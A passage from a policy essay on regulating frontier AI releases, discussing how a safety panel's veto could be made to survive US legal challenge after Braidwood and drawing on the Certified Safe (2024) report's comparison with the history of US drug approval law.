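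In the United States, giving the panel a final veto would face a legal problem. The Supreme Court upheld a health panel's power in *Braidwood* partly because the health secretary could review its recommendations and dismiss its members. A legally safer design would make the panel's refusal stand unless a Senate-confirmed official personally reversed it, with published reasons and a waiting period. This is weaker than a true veto, but a model would stay blocked if officials did nothing, and one of them would have to sign any decision to release it.

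*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that urges governments to consider approval rules for frontier AI, recommends several preparations before those rules are applied. Carpenter and Ezell note that US drug law began in 1906 without the power to refuse new drugs. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, both after a crisis. They warn that this gradual approach could fail with AI, because the worst harms might leave no chance to learn from them. That is a reason to create the narrow veto early and let the panel only advise on everything else. A public record of the panel's votes would show over time how often it and the agency had each been right, which nobody can currently estimate.
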